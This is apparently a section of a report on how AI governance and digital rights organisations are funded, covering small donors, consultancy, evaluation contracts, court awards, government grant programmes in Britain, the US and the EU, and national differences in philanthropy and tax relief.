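Membership income is steady but grows slowly. noyb had about 5,100 supporting members in January 2024 and 5,400 at the end of 2025. Bits of Freedom gained 355 regular donors in 2025, a rise of 11%. Its income from individuals rose by only 2%, partly because the new donors had paid for just part of the year. Its staff costs rose by 43%, so foundations had to cover more of the budget. It expects individuals to supply 20% of its income in 2026, down from 26%.

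Other kinds of private income are much less predictable. Bits of Freedom's income from companies fell by almost half in 2025, after it lost one large corporate donor. Income from legacies depends on when supporters die. EFF can tolerate such swings because it has large reserves. Its tax return for the year to June 2025 shows a deficit of $4.2 million, but also $56 million in net assets, enough for more than two years of spending (EFF, 2026).

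None of the six organisations publishes what it costs to recruit a member. EFF spent $3.4 million on fundraising that year, or 17 cents for each dollar given, but this covers work on legacies and foundation grants as well as memberships. It also includes some of the cost of gifts for members, for which EFF paid a screen-printing firm $139,035. epicenter.works reports spending only €1,472 on fundraising and public relations, presumably excluding staff time.

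Bits of Freedom plans to spend €272,000 on communications in 2026, four times as much as in 2025, while expecting only €11,000 more from individuals. Not all of this spending is meant to raise money, but an organisation that relied on small donors would have to pay for this kind of communications work long before donations covered the cost.

### How many monthly donors would a team of five need?

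In 2025 noyb spent about €64,000 for each of its 20 staff, including rent and other costs. At that rate, a team of five would cost about €320,000 a year. Regular donors to Bits of Freedom give roughly €100 a year each, and noyb's members pay about the same. The team would need 3,200 such donors to cover its costs, assuming that none left and that recruiting them was free.

Suppose instead that one donor in five leaves each year and that recruiting a replacement costs €120. Both figures are invented, but they are plausible for a group that pays for advertising or street fundraisers.

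| For each donor, each year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts | €100 |
| Replacing the donors who leave (0.2 × €120) | −€24 |
| Left for the team | €76 |

The team now needs about 4,200 donors. It would need about 8,900 if each gave €5 a month, and about 2,050 if each gave €15. Tripling the gift cuts the number of donors needed by more than two-thirds because replacing a donor costs the same whatever the size of the gift.

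Getting started is harder still, because recruiting the first 4,200 donors at €120 each would cost about €500,000, more than the team's budget for a year and a half. A new group would need a foundation grant, many volunteers or a lot of free publicity. Bits of Freedom, founded in 1999, still has only 3,591 regular donors.

Membership dues would pay for fewer posts at American research salaries. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an appeal by a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts. Five posts at that average cost would need $1.6 million a year. EFF appears to receive about $140 a year in dues from each member, so paying for the five posts would take more than 11,000 such members, before any recruitment costs.

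### Which subjects attract small donors

People seem most willing to donate when a group is suing a familiar company that has wronged them. Bits of Freedom attributes its new donors partly to its lawsuit against Meta and a campaign to reduce dependence on big technology companies. Most of noyb's cases also involve named companies and ordinary users' data.

AlgorithmWatch has a larger budget than noyb, but received €35,379 in donations in 2025, enough to pay its staff for about nine days. The year before, it received €91,614. This may be partly because its subject, how automated systems treat people, is less familiar than noyb's, and many of those people never learn that software made a decision about them. noyb may also attract more donations because its founder, Max Schrems, was well known for his lawsuits against Facebook before he set it up, and because it has always asked the public for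 money.

Small donors pay for AI work, often through groups they joined to protect their privacy. The privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI, including one over ChatGPT falsely describing a real person as a child murderer, and sent Meta a legal demand over its use of personal data to train AI. Membership fees suit this work because noyb can spend them on a new subject without asking a funder. Membership fees are less likely to pay for work on subjects that few people encounter in daily life, such as testing standards for advanced models.

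Among catastrophic-risk organisations, PauseAI has tried hardest to attract small donors, though the sums are modest. In one December appeal it sought €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, costs about £100,000 a year, according to Joseph Miller, and the international organisation had paid for everything but could promise money only until the middle of 2026. PauseAI UK then reported raising about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members. That rate would cover more than three-quarters of its costs over a year, but groups usually raise more when they are about to run out of money than in ordinary months.

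Campaigners like these may have few alternatives. Holly Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, argued that many charitable funders exclude her organisation because it is political, so small gifts help it more than they would help an established fund. She was asking for votes in a fundraising contest, but legal limits on lobbying by American charities make her claim believable.

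### Why research institutes rarely have members

Members give a campaign group influence as well as money. EFF believes that when it tells a court or Congress it speaks for 30,000 people, "the courts and legislators listen more closely". A research institute gains much less from such a claim, because its number of supporters has no bearing on whether its findings are right. Members who joined to support a cause might also object to findings that weakened it.

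Large grants also leave institutes with little reason to recruit members. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 equalled a year's dues from about 160,000 EFF members. Epoch AI also receives smaller gifts, but names only donors who give $70,000 or more. Forethought's budget for 13 staff positions is slightly larger than EFF's total from gifts under $1,000.

This is a sensible choice while large donors are generous. But an institute that loses its main funder can't replace the money with memberships within a year, since it has no list of supporters and no fundraising staff. A small membership would give it a little money that no grantmaker could withdraw, though probably enough to pay for one or two researchers at most.

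### Consultancy and training

Only part of the income from consultancy can pay for independent work, because staff have to spend time on what the client wants. Suppose an institute charges €40,000 for a report that takes one researcher six months. At noyb's costs, the researcher's time costs €32,000, which leaves €8,000 for the institute's own priorities. If the report takes two months longer than expected, the institute loses money on it. Tax rules can also add paperwork. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, based in the Netherlands, pays VAT on its consultancy income, according to ECNL (2026), although it doesn't pay corporate income tax.

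An organisation that does consulting may also avoid publishing criticism that could lose it the next contract, or learn things about a client that it has promised to keep secret. Selling to many clients reduces the first problem but not the second.

Training carries less risk but brings in little. epicenter.works ran 187 workshops in 2025 and earned €30,760 from all its paid services, so each workshop brought in at most €164 on average. In Australia, Digital Rights Watch's *Donation transparency* lists A$5,000 for teaching a course on human rights and technology policy. The group received much more from companies it might criticise, including A$20,000 from Google and A$21,475 from Apple.

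Some groups have rules to limit such dependence. Bits of Freedom takes no money from governments or the big technology companies. EDRi, the European Digital Rights network, allows companies to provide up to 30% of its budget, with no single donation above 7.5% of the previous year's income. These rules cover donations, but a group that sells services could set similar limits for its clients.

### Selling evaluations to the organisations being assessed

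Contracts to test AI models create a sharper conflict of interest, because the client may be the model's developer. The developer can decide which version the evaluator sees, how long the tests last and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that depends on repeat business also has a reason to soften its criticism. Auditors have faced the same conflict for over a century, because the companies they audit pay them.

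Epoch AI, whose clients include several AI developers, has had trouble with such a contract. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing it earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. The secrecy made people doubt the score, although nobody showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems.

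METR and Epoch AI both do paid work for the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These contracts give them income independent of developers, but could make it awkward for them to criticise the office for weak enforcement.

Better contract terms can reduce these conflicts. Before testing begins, a client could agree to pay a fixed fee whatever the results and to let the evaluator publish them. Very few evaluators could refuse all paid work unless a foundation or government covered their costs.

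### Money from court cases

American courts sometimes give non-profits the part of a class-action settlement that is hard to distribute to the people harmed. Lawyers call this a cy pres award. EFF received $6.1 million in such awards in the year to June 2024, including $5.7 million from one case against Wells Fargo, and $474,000 the following year. An organisation can use this money to build reserves, but it would be reckless to hire permanent staff in the hope of another award.

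The lawyers who negotiate a settlement usually propose the recipients, subject to a judge's approval, so a non-profit may want to stay on good terms with those lawyers. Defendants can influence the choice too. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2018, objectors complained that Google had already donated to some of the institutions due to receive money from its $8.5 million privacy settlement.

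Some American laws require the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, but EFF received no such payments in the year to June 2024.

European groups have fewer chances to make money by winning in court. noyb is approved in Austria and Ireland to bring collective cases, in which it could seek compensation for thousands or millions of users. The users would receive any compensation, but noyb could face large costs if it lost. Investors can finance such cases where national law allows it, usually in return for a share of the proceeds, but they may prefer a quick settlement to a ruling that changes the law. EU rules therefore forbid investors from improperly influencing the group's decisions.

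### Has public concern about AI raised small donations?

The 2025 accounts show little sign that AI is bringing in more members or donations. noyb's membership grew by about 3%. Bits of Freedom did better, but it credits campaigns about Meta and the big technology companies in general. AlgorithmWatch, whose work is most clearly about AI, lost more than half its donations. EFF's total contributions fell from $22.0 million to $19.5 million in the year to June 2025, though a change in legacies could easily explain the drop.

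Wikimedia Deutschland, which supports Wikipedia in Germany, has far more donors than any of these groups. Its donations rose from €11.7 million to €12.3 million in 2025, more than it had expected. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Finances* attributes the increase to the changed political situation worldwide and doesn't mention AI.

PauseAI UK's appeal suggests that some people worried about AI will pay for a campaign, but £13,000 is too little to be evidence of a wider trend. Most groups will publish their 2026 accounts in mid-2027. The clearest evidence of a change would be if several groups gained regular donors after campaigns about AI itself and kept them for a year.

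## What do governments pay for, and on what terms?

Governments could give civil society organisations an income that does not depend on AI share prices or on recruiting thousands of donors. So far they have mostly paid universities to research AI safety. Campaign groups get little of this money, and most governments forbid recipients from spending it on lobbying.

### Which public money can pay for advocacy?

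Public money comes in several forms. A research grant pays for a project researchers have proposed, such as a new way of testing AI models. An operating grant pays an organisation's running costs, including rent and permanent staff. Under a contract, a government department buys a report or service it has specified. Governments also give money to arm's-length bodies, such as research councils, which choose recipients without asking ministers.

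Operating grants are the most useful form of government funding for advocacy, because they cover running costs such as policy staff. The European Union offers them to some networks and think tanks. In Britain and the United States, central government money for work on AI comes almost entirely as research grants and contracts.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, doesn't let its grantees spend grant money on lobbying, whether by an outside firm or their own staff (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). In 2016 the British government planned a much stricter clause forbidding any use of grants to influence Parliament or government. After charities and scientists protested, ministers adopted narrower rules that still let grantees give evidence to parliamentary committees.

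American charities can't spend federal grants on lobbying either, but they may lobby with other money, up to the usual limit. A 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbies can't receive federal grants at all, so a group that runs both a charity and a 501(c)(4) must keep federal money in the charity.

The EU has no general ban on advocacy by its grantees, and some of its programmes exist partly to help civil society take part in policymaking. Since 2024, however, the European Commission has discouraged grant agreements that describe in detail how a group will lobby EU institutions.

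A contract pays only for what the client ordered. In 2025, for example, the EU's AI Office put out a tender of about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose AI models. Clients can also keep the results private. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American child-welfare system that scores 3.9 million children. Eticas found that the system in practice detected poverty. It delivered the report in March 2020, but neither that report nor its audit of a national job-matching system has ever been released.

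### Britain's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, so much of Britain's spending on AI safety stays inside government. Its largest programme for outsiders, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

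This £27 million combines public and private money. OpenAI supplied 21% of it, and the other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Manifund found no breakdown by funder, so outsiders can't tell how much British taxpayers paid.

The companies may also have had some say over the grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the start, so they could have favoured some projects over others. However, the final assessment panel included none of the institute staff who had helped applicants with their proposals. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the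 expert advisory board includes a researcher from Google DeepMind and the head of Redwood Research, the safety group that Coefficient funds.

The institute was about as selective as private funders. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Awards averaged about £450,000 and normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute announced the winners more than five months after applications closed on 10 September 2025, a wait roughly as long as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

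Non-profits can apply on the same terms as universities if they are legally registered in their own country, for example as an American 501(c)(3), according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The institute also accepts proposals on governance and policy if they fit its research priorities. But the three winners it describes at length are all doing technical or theoretical work: economists at Yale and MIT, a team at Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI systems.

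Applying was fairly easy. The main parts of the first form had a combined limit of 1,200 words, and shortlisted applicants then had three or four weeks to improve their proposals with help from one of the institute's researchers. The grant covers all eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration, which is more generous than a 10% overhead cap.

Meeting the institute's terms is harder than winning its funding. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. It checks applicants' finances, rarely negotiates its terms, and may ask for some of the money back if a project fails. Projects that it funds directly should last four to six months, which leaves little time to recruit staff.

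Suppose a small think tank wins £300,000 for a year's work and spends £25,000 a month. It claims January's costs at the start of February and gets paid at the start of March. By then it has spent £50,000 of its own money. If it misses a milestone and the payment comes a month late, it will have spent £75,000. A university could easily cover this, but a group with £40,000 in the bank couldn't pay its staff. The institute will consider making one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

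British subsidy rules may also be an obstacle for groups that sell evaluations. The rules are generally lenient towards non-profits, but a non-profit that sells services on a market may count as an enterprise. It could then become ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public support over three financial years.

Organisations also cannot plan around the next funding round. In February 2026 the UK government promised that a second round would open that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely" and mentions only further academic grants.

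### Who wins British grants?

An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems from AI failures. Its subjects included workers' rights, privacy and misinformation, so it should have suited civil society better than the Alignment Project. Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications for grants of up to £200,000 each.

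Universities led 17 of the 20 winning projects listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The other three leaders were the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), a health technology company and the research centre of the government's workplace safety regulator. No campaign group, union or rights organisation led a project, although one team planned to develop training on AI risks for union workers.

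This doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased against campaigners, because the institute hasn't said how many applied. More than 150 outside reviewers helped judge the proposals on their merit and likely impact, and academics have much more practice writing for such reviewers. Still, a rights group that wants this money would probably do best to join a university's bid. The Ada Lovelace Institute has done this in BRAID, a responsible AI programme that the University of Edinburgh leads with money from a research council.

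The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund was open only to universities and non-profits. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, paid in arrears, according to the institute's *Grants*.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an arm's-length body that backs risky science, has a larger programme than any of these. It set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared these British sums with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The British government looks like the bigger funder under that narrow definition, but Open Philanthropy's total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year was $168 million.

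ARIA offers little to groups that monitor government. Its programme funds mathematics and engineering, and Parliament exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use the Act to ask how it chose its grantees.

### AI Forge and the American cuts

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, pays for much of American university research. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's page on AI funding, lists the aims as new discoveries, their use by American companies, and a trained workforce. Non-profits can apply for many NSF grants if they do research or education, but an advocacy group would usually need an academic partner.

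NSF has sometimes pooled its money with philanthropy. In 2023 it launched a $20 million programme on safe AI systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the first awards went to university researchers.

In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Forge, which funds research on understanding AI models, controlling them and protecting them from attack, for national security. The organisers agreed on 15 research challenges at a workshop with defence and intelligence officials and, according to DARPA, eight leading AI companies. The groups the organisers name include no civil society organisations.

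Only American universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge. Each may submit one abstract per round, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Participants who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, must fill in security forms and upload two identity documents. DARPA first suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the cap in the first round was $1.5 million. Projects last a year. A second round accepted abstracts until 6 November 2026.

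A non-profit called Riverside Research runs the selection process and signs the agreements with universities. A careless count of federal funding for non-profits could therefore include the whole programme. But an AI policy institute can take part only as a university's subcontractor or consultant, and only with Riverside's approval.

The Trump administration has made federal grants less dependable. In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation and on inequality in science. Within about six weeks it had ended more than 1,500 grants, worth over $1 billion when awarded. Courts later restored some of them. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to include terms that let the agency end a grant whenever it no longer serves the government's priorities.

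The White House also asked Congress to cut NSF's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and approved about $8.75 billion. The total therefore fell by only a few per cent, but a researcher studying AI-generated lies about elections now has good reason to doubt that a three-year grant will last three years. (The closure of most programmes at USAID, the foreign aid agency, did more damage to organisations outside the United States.)

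### CERV, Horizon Europe and why small groups stay away

The EU's one programme meant largely for civil society is Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values (CERV), which has about €1.55 billion for 2021–2027. It funds work on subjects from violence against women to the remembrance of Europe's past. It gives project and operating grants, and pays national intermediaries to pass smaller sums on to local groups.

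One of the five priorities in a 2023 CERV call was holding governments and companies to account for automated decisions that affect people's rights. The call had €16 million for all five priorities and a minimum grant of €75,000, according to the European AI & Society Fund. If the Commission split the money equally, each priority got €3.2 million, enough for at most 42 grants per priority across the EU.

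The fund hired outside grant writers to help its grantees apply. Some still chose not to because of the heavy paperwork. This evidence dates from 2023, but their caution seems reasonable given the sums involved.

CERV usually pays 90% of a project's recognised costs, and it recognises overheads only up to 7% of direct costs. At those rates, a small group that gets the minimum grant and has overheads of 20% of direct costs would have to find about a fifth of the project's full cost elsewhere.

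| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff, travel and workshops | €77,900 |
| Overheads that the EU recognises, at 7% | €5,450 |
| Total that the EU recognises | €83,350 |
| EU grant, at 90% | €75,000 |
| Real overheads, at 20% | €15,600 |
| Real cost of the project | €93,500 |
| Money the group must find elsewhere | €18,500 |

The group needs another €18,500 of core money to win €75,000, on top of the weeks its staff spend on the application. That is more than a quarter of the €64,000 a year that the European AI & Society Fund gives an average renewed grantee. A larger organisation can spread the cost of a finance officer and a grant writer over many projects. But the EU pays much of a CERV grant in advance, so cash flow is a smaller problem than in Britain.

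The fund also found that established groups in fields such as health had easier access to EU money. CERV may therefore fund AI work at organisations that see it as a sideline, while digital rights specialists continue to depend on foundations.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a budget of roughly €95 billion, about 60 times CERV's over the same seven years. Its financial terms are also better, as it normally pays non-profits all their direct costs plus 25% for overheads. But funding is hard to get because most projects need at least three organisations from different countries, and research institutes usually win. In a call on the "human-friendly" use of AI, planned for October 2023, the Commission encouraged many kinds of organisation to apply but did not mention civil society, even though the subjects included rights and bias.

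Some groups join Horizon projects as partners. AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, for instance, took part in FINDHR, which studied discrimination by hiring software. A partner is paid for its share of the research, but the university leading the project normally handles the application and has the most influence over the plan.

### The dispute over paying NGOs

Politicians have fought over EU operating grants since early 2025. The dispute began with LIFE, the EU's environment programme, which was paying about €15 million a year towards the running costs of environmental groups. Members of the European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of paying these groups to lobby for its own climate policies.

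In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some groups' work programmes had included specific advocacy and "undue lobbying activities". It had warned staff about agreements of this kind in May 2024 guidance. Also in April 2025, the European Court of Auditors reported that information on EU money for NGOs was unreliable and that the Commission hadn't clearly disclosed the advocacy it was funding. Parliament then set up a working group to examine NGO contracts.

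There is strong evidence of poor disclosure but much weaker evidence that the Commission directed the lobbying, because the groups wrote their own work programmes, which the Commission attached to the grant agreements. Defenders of the grants point out that companies spend far more on lobbying in Brussels, and that without public money only groups with rich donors could answer them.

The dispute affects AI groups that take operating grants, even though it wasn't about AI. A digital rights network that wanted to stop changes to the AI Act would now be wise to leave its plans for meeting members of Parliament out of the work programme, and to pay for those meetings with other funding, if it has any.

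In July 2025 the Commission proposed replacing CERV from 2028 with part of a new programme called AgoraEU. AgoraEU would have €8.6 billion over seven years, with about €3.6 billion for democracy, equality and rights. That is more than twice CERV's budget, before adjusting for inflation. Horizon Europe would grow to €175 billion. The €3.6 billion and €175 billion both depend on negotiations between the Parliament and the member states, and it isn't clear how much of the €3.6 billion would pay for running costs. For small organisations, a lower minimum grant or more money for intermediaries could matter more than the total.

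### Germany, the Netherlands, France and Canada

National governments publish figures for AI programmes, but seldom the share that goes to independent scrutiny.

Germany has experimented with letting a civil society organisation choose grantees. The research ministry paid for the Prototype Fund, through which the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany for years gave developers up to €47,500 each for open-source software in the public interest. These grants are small and simple, unlike CERV's, but they can't support a campaign. The much larger federal programme *Demokratie leben!* had about €182 million in 2024 for work on democracy and against extremism, and AI is at most a small part of that work.

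In 2022, the Dutch national research council awarded about €10 million to five laboratories studying ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. In these laboratories, universities work with companies, public bodies and community groups.

France used its AI summit in February 2025 to launch Current AI, the $400 million partnership that Ford, MacArthur and others backed. Its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. About ten governments supported it, as did Google and Salesforce, but not all of those governments gave money. The $400 million therefore can't be counted as public spending, French or otherwise. France also created a national institute for testing advanced AI, INESIA, but it links existing state bodies and isn't a new source of grants.

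Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. That was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than 0.5% of Brazil's $4.25 billion national AI plan, or at most about $21 million, is for oversight and governance. The categories differ, but both governments planned to spend much less on checking AI than on building it.

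Canada also has an example of company money funding work at a body close to government. CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal, supports the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) states that Google.org paid for this CEIMIA study of how different countries' AI rules could work together.

### The main programmes side by side

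| Programme | Amount | Who may apply | Size of grant | What reaches civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27m | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | £50,000–£1m | At least one non-profit, LawZero |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | At most £4m | Universities, businesses and non-profits | Up to £200,000 | No project led by a campaign or rights group |
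| AI Forge (US) | No total given | US universities and military academies | Up to $1.5m in the first round | Subcontracts only |
| CERV, one 2023 call (EU) | €16m for five priorities | Mainly non-profits and public bodies | At least €75,000 | Probably most of it |
| Horizon Europe (EU) | About €95bn, all subjects, 2021–2027 | Mostly international partnerships | Often millions, shared among partners | A small share, usually as partners |

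The programme that suits civil society best is among the smallest, and AI was only part of one of its five priorities. The large sums go to research that universities are better placed to do. Some of that is reasonable, since a campaign group can't do Stanford's work on training algorithms. But governments have no comparable programme for groups that investigate how welfare offices or police forces use AI.

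### Does public money make an organisation independent?

Supporters of public funding argue that it frees organisations from depending on AI companies or a few rich donors. An evaluator with a government grant can publish bad results about a model without losing the model's developer as a client. A group can also work on a subject that no rich donor wants to fund. A government's budget wouldn't fall by 80% if AI shares did, although a recession could still lead to cuts.

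Critics reply that the organisation then depends on the government instead. Governments write the rules for AI and also use it to detect benefit fraud, police borders and choose military targets. A group that relies on a ministry's grants has a reason to soften its criticism of that ministry. Critics can also point to the American cuts, in which researchers lost their grants because a new government disliked their subjects.

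Politicians can put pressure on grantees without cutting their funding. In February 2025, the day after winning the German election, the Christian Democrats sent the outgoing government 551 questions about the political neutrality of organisations receiving public money. Many had taken part in or supported protests against the party. Any group on the list could see that its next grant might depend on keeping quiet.

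Neither side's argument fits every programme. The Alignment Project gives little independence from AI companies, because such companies helped to pay for it. BEUC, which represents consumer associations in Brussels, has long received EU operating grants, but in November 2025 it publicly attacked the Commission's plan to loosen digital rules. BEUC has income from its members, so it could survive losing the grant.

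The terms of funding therefore matter more to an organisation's independence than whether the money is public. A five-year operating grant from an arm's-length body leaves an organisation much freer than a one-year contract with the ministry it studies. Limiting how much comes from any single source also helps. noyb aims to take less than 10% of its budget from any funder other than its members, which would reduce the influence of any one funder, whether a ministry or a billionaire.

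## Why does philanthropic money differ so much between rich countries?

Philanthropy supplies only a small part of non-profits' income in every rich country, including the United States. Most of their income comes from governments and from fees, such as tuition and hospital charges. Unusually, many AI governance groups depend on gifts and grants, so national differences in giving affect them more than they affect a hospital.

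### What non-profits in general live on

The most thorough comparison comes from the Johns Hopkins Comparative Nonprofit Sector Project. Its researchers counted an organisation as a non-profit if it was separate from government, ran its own affairs, involved some voluntary participation and did not distribute profits to its owners. Teams in 22 countries collected income figures for 1995, and staff at Johns Hopkins checked them. On average, fees supplied 49% of income, governments 40% and philanthropy 11%, according to the project's *Civil Society in Comparative Perspective*.

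| Country, 1995 | Government | Fees | Philanthropy | Philanthropy if volunteers' time counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 57% | 13% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 45% | 9% | 29% |
| France | 58% | 35% | 8% | 47% |
| Germany | 64% | 32% | 3% | 36% |
| Netherlands | 59% | 39% | 2% | 24% |
| Spain | 32% | 49% | 19% | 36% |
| Japan | 45% | 52% | 3% | no figure |

The last column, from The Christian Science Monitor's *So who in the world gives the most?* (2000), adds the project's estimate of the value of volunteers' work. With that included, France is far ahead of the United States. The cash column matters more for AI governance, because volunteers can join a protest march but can rarely spend months testing a model.

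The figures are more than 30 years old, though the American pattern has changed little. Independent Sector's *America's Nonprofit Sector* (2022), a fact sheet with data from the mid-2010s, still puts giving at 13% of income.

A bigger problem is that schools, hospitals and social services dominate the totals. Advocacy groups made up only about 2% of the sector, as Wang shows in *Money and Autonomy* (2006). The data also combine gifts from foundations, companies and individuals, and leave out money from abroad, on which many European AI groups rely. A high share for philanthropy can also reflect low government funding. Wang gives this explanation for Central and Eastern Europe, where philanthropy supplied about 21% of non-profit income.

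### How much people and foundations give

In 2016 the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, compared giving by individuals across 24 countries. The national totals shown below alongside its figures are more recent, but countries differ in what they count.

| Country | Individuals' gifts, share of GDP | A more recent national total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.44% | About $590bn from all donors, 2024 |
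| United Kingdom | 0.54% | About £15bn from individuals, 2024 |
| Netherlands | 0.30% | About €5.6bn from all donors, 2020 |
| Germany | 0.17% | About €5bn from individuals, 2024 |
| Japan | 0.12% | About ¥1.2tn from individuals, 2020 |
| France | 0.11% | About €8.5bn from individuals and companies, 2019 |
| Switzerland | 0.09% | More than CHF 2bn to charities, 2023 |

The American lead is far too large to be explained by differences in measurement, but the ranking of the lowest countries isn't reliable. Switzerland's CHF 2 billion is roughly 0.25% of its GDP, almost three times the figure in the middle column, partly because it includes gifts from institutions. More than half of the Japanese total went through a scheme in which people pay part of their local tax to another town and often receive goods such as beef or fruit in return.

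American foundations gave about $110 billion in 2024, far more than those of any other country. But Swiss foundations hold roughly CHF 140 billion, or about CHF 15,000 for each resident, while American foundations hold around $5,000 for each resident. Germany has about 26,000 foundations, which spend more than €5 billion a year, and France has far fewer. Britain's Wellcome Trust alone spends more than £1 billion a year, nearly all of it on health research. The Nippon Foundation, one of Japan's largest, gets its income from public betting on motorboat races.

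A country can therefore have modest public giving and rich foundations, as Switzerland does. The Swiss funder Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026.

### Social origins theory

Germany and France combined high welfare spending with large non-profit sectors. This contradicted economists' long-standing argument that non-profits supply what governments and markets fail to provide. If that were so, countries with generous welfare states should have small non-profit sectors.

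Salamon and Anheier (1998), in *Social Origins of Civil Society*, proposed that the difference came from which social groups held power while each country built its modern institutions. They sorted seven countries into four types.

| Type | Welfare spending | Non-profit sector | Who had the upper hand | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Low | Large | A middle class hostile to state welfare | US, UK |
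| Social democratic | High | Small | Working-class parties and their allies | Sweden, Italy |
| Corporatist | High | Large | A state that made deals with churches and other elites | Germany, France |
| Statist | Low | Small | A state acting for itself or for business | Japan |

In the late nineteenth century, Germany's rulers feared radical workers, so they built a welfare system and gave the churches a large part in running it. This arrangement grew into the principle of subsidiarity, under which the group closest to a problem deals with it first and the state works through that group. Church charities such as Caritas still run hospitals and nursing homes largely with public money. A German non-profit can therefore become very large without learning to raise money from rich individuals.

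The theory also predicts where non-profits get their money. Private giving should make up an above-average share of their income in liberal and social democratic countries, government money in corporatist ones, and fees in statist ones. Philanthropy's share was almost twice the average in the liberal countries, as predicted, but in the social democratic countries the above-average source was fees.

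Seven countries are very few for a theory with four types, one of which has Japan as its only example. The gap between low and high social welfare spending is also small. Britain counts as low at 20% of GDP, while Germany and Italy count as high at 23%. Italy is the most awkward case, since a fascist government, not a workers' party, built much of its welfare state in the 1920s. Salamon and Anheier reply that Italy reached the same result through a "slightly different route", but allowing for different routes makes the theory hard to disprove.

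Salamon, Sokolowski and Haddock restated the argument in *Explaining Civil Society Development* (2017), using the project's later data. Adding countries helps with the small sample, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that scholars who already know how a country turned out can always find a history to fit.

A more practical weakness for AI funding is that the theory explains the size of the sector but little about foundations. France and Germany look similar in the Johns Hopkins data, yet a Berlin think tank can approach many more foundations than a Paris one. The theory helps explain why German welfare charities rely on public money, but not why the largest donors to AI safety are American.

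### Where the technology fortunes are

Those donors are American mainly because American technology companies made them rich. Dustin Moskovitz's money came from Facebook, and the founders of Anthropic own shares in the company, which is worth more than $1 trillion. People who made their fortunes in software are also more likely to know AI researchers and to take their warnings seriously.

Germany has many billionaires. *Forbes* counted 171 there in 2025, about two per million residents, and 902 in the United States, just under three per million. The American fortunes were larger, totalling $6.8 trillion against roughly $0.8 trillion, and many more of them came from technology. Germany's richest man, Dieter Schwarz, owns the Lidl supermarkets. His foundation spends heavily on AI, but the money goes to university posts and an AI business park in Heilbronn rather than to groups that scrutinise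 the technology.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, is the obvious European exception. Few foundations in Europe have given as much for work on AI risk as he has, which shows how much a single fortune can matter.

### What a gift of 100 costs the donor

Tax relief lowers the cost of giving. In Britain, when a donor gives £80, the charity can reclaim £20 of basic-rate tax and so receive £100. A donor who pays tax at 45% can also claim back £25, which reduces the cost of the gift to £55.

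Under the 2026 rules, a cash gift that leaves the charity with 100 costs roughly this much:

| Country | Middle-income donor | Donor in the top tax band |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $78 | $65 |
| United Kingdom | £80 | £55 |
| Germany | €70 | €53 |
| France | €34 | €34 |

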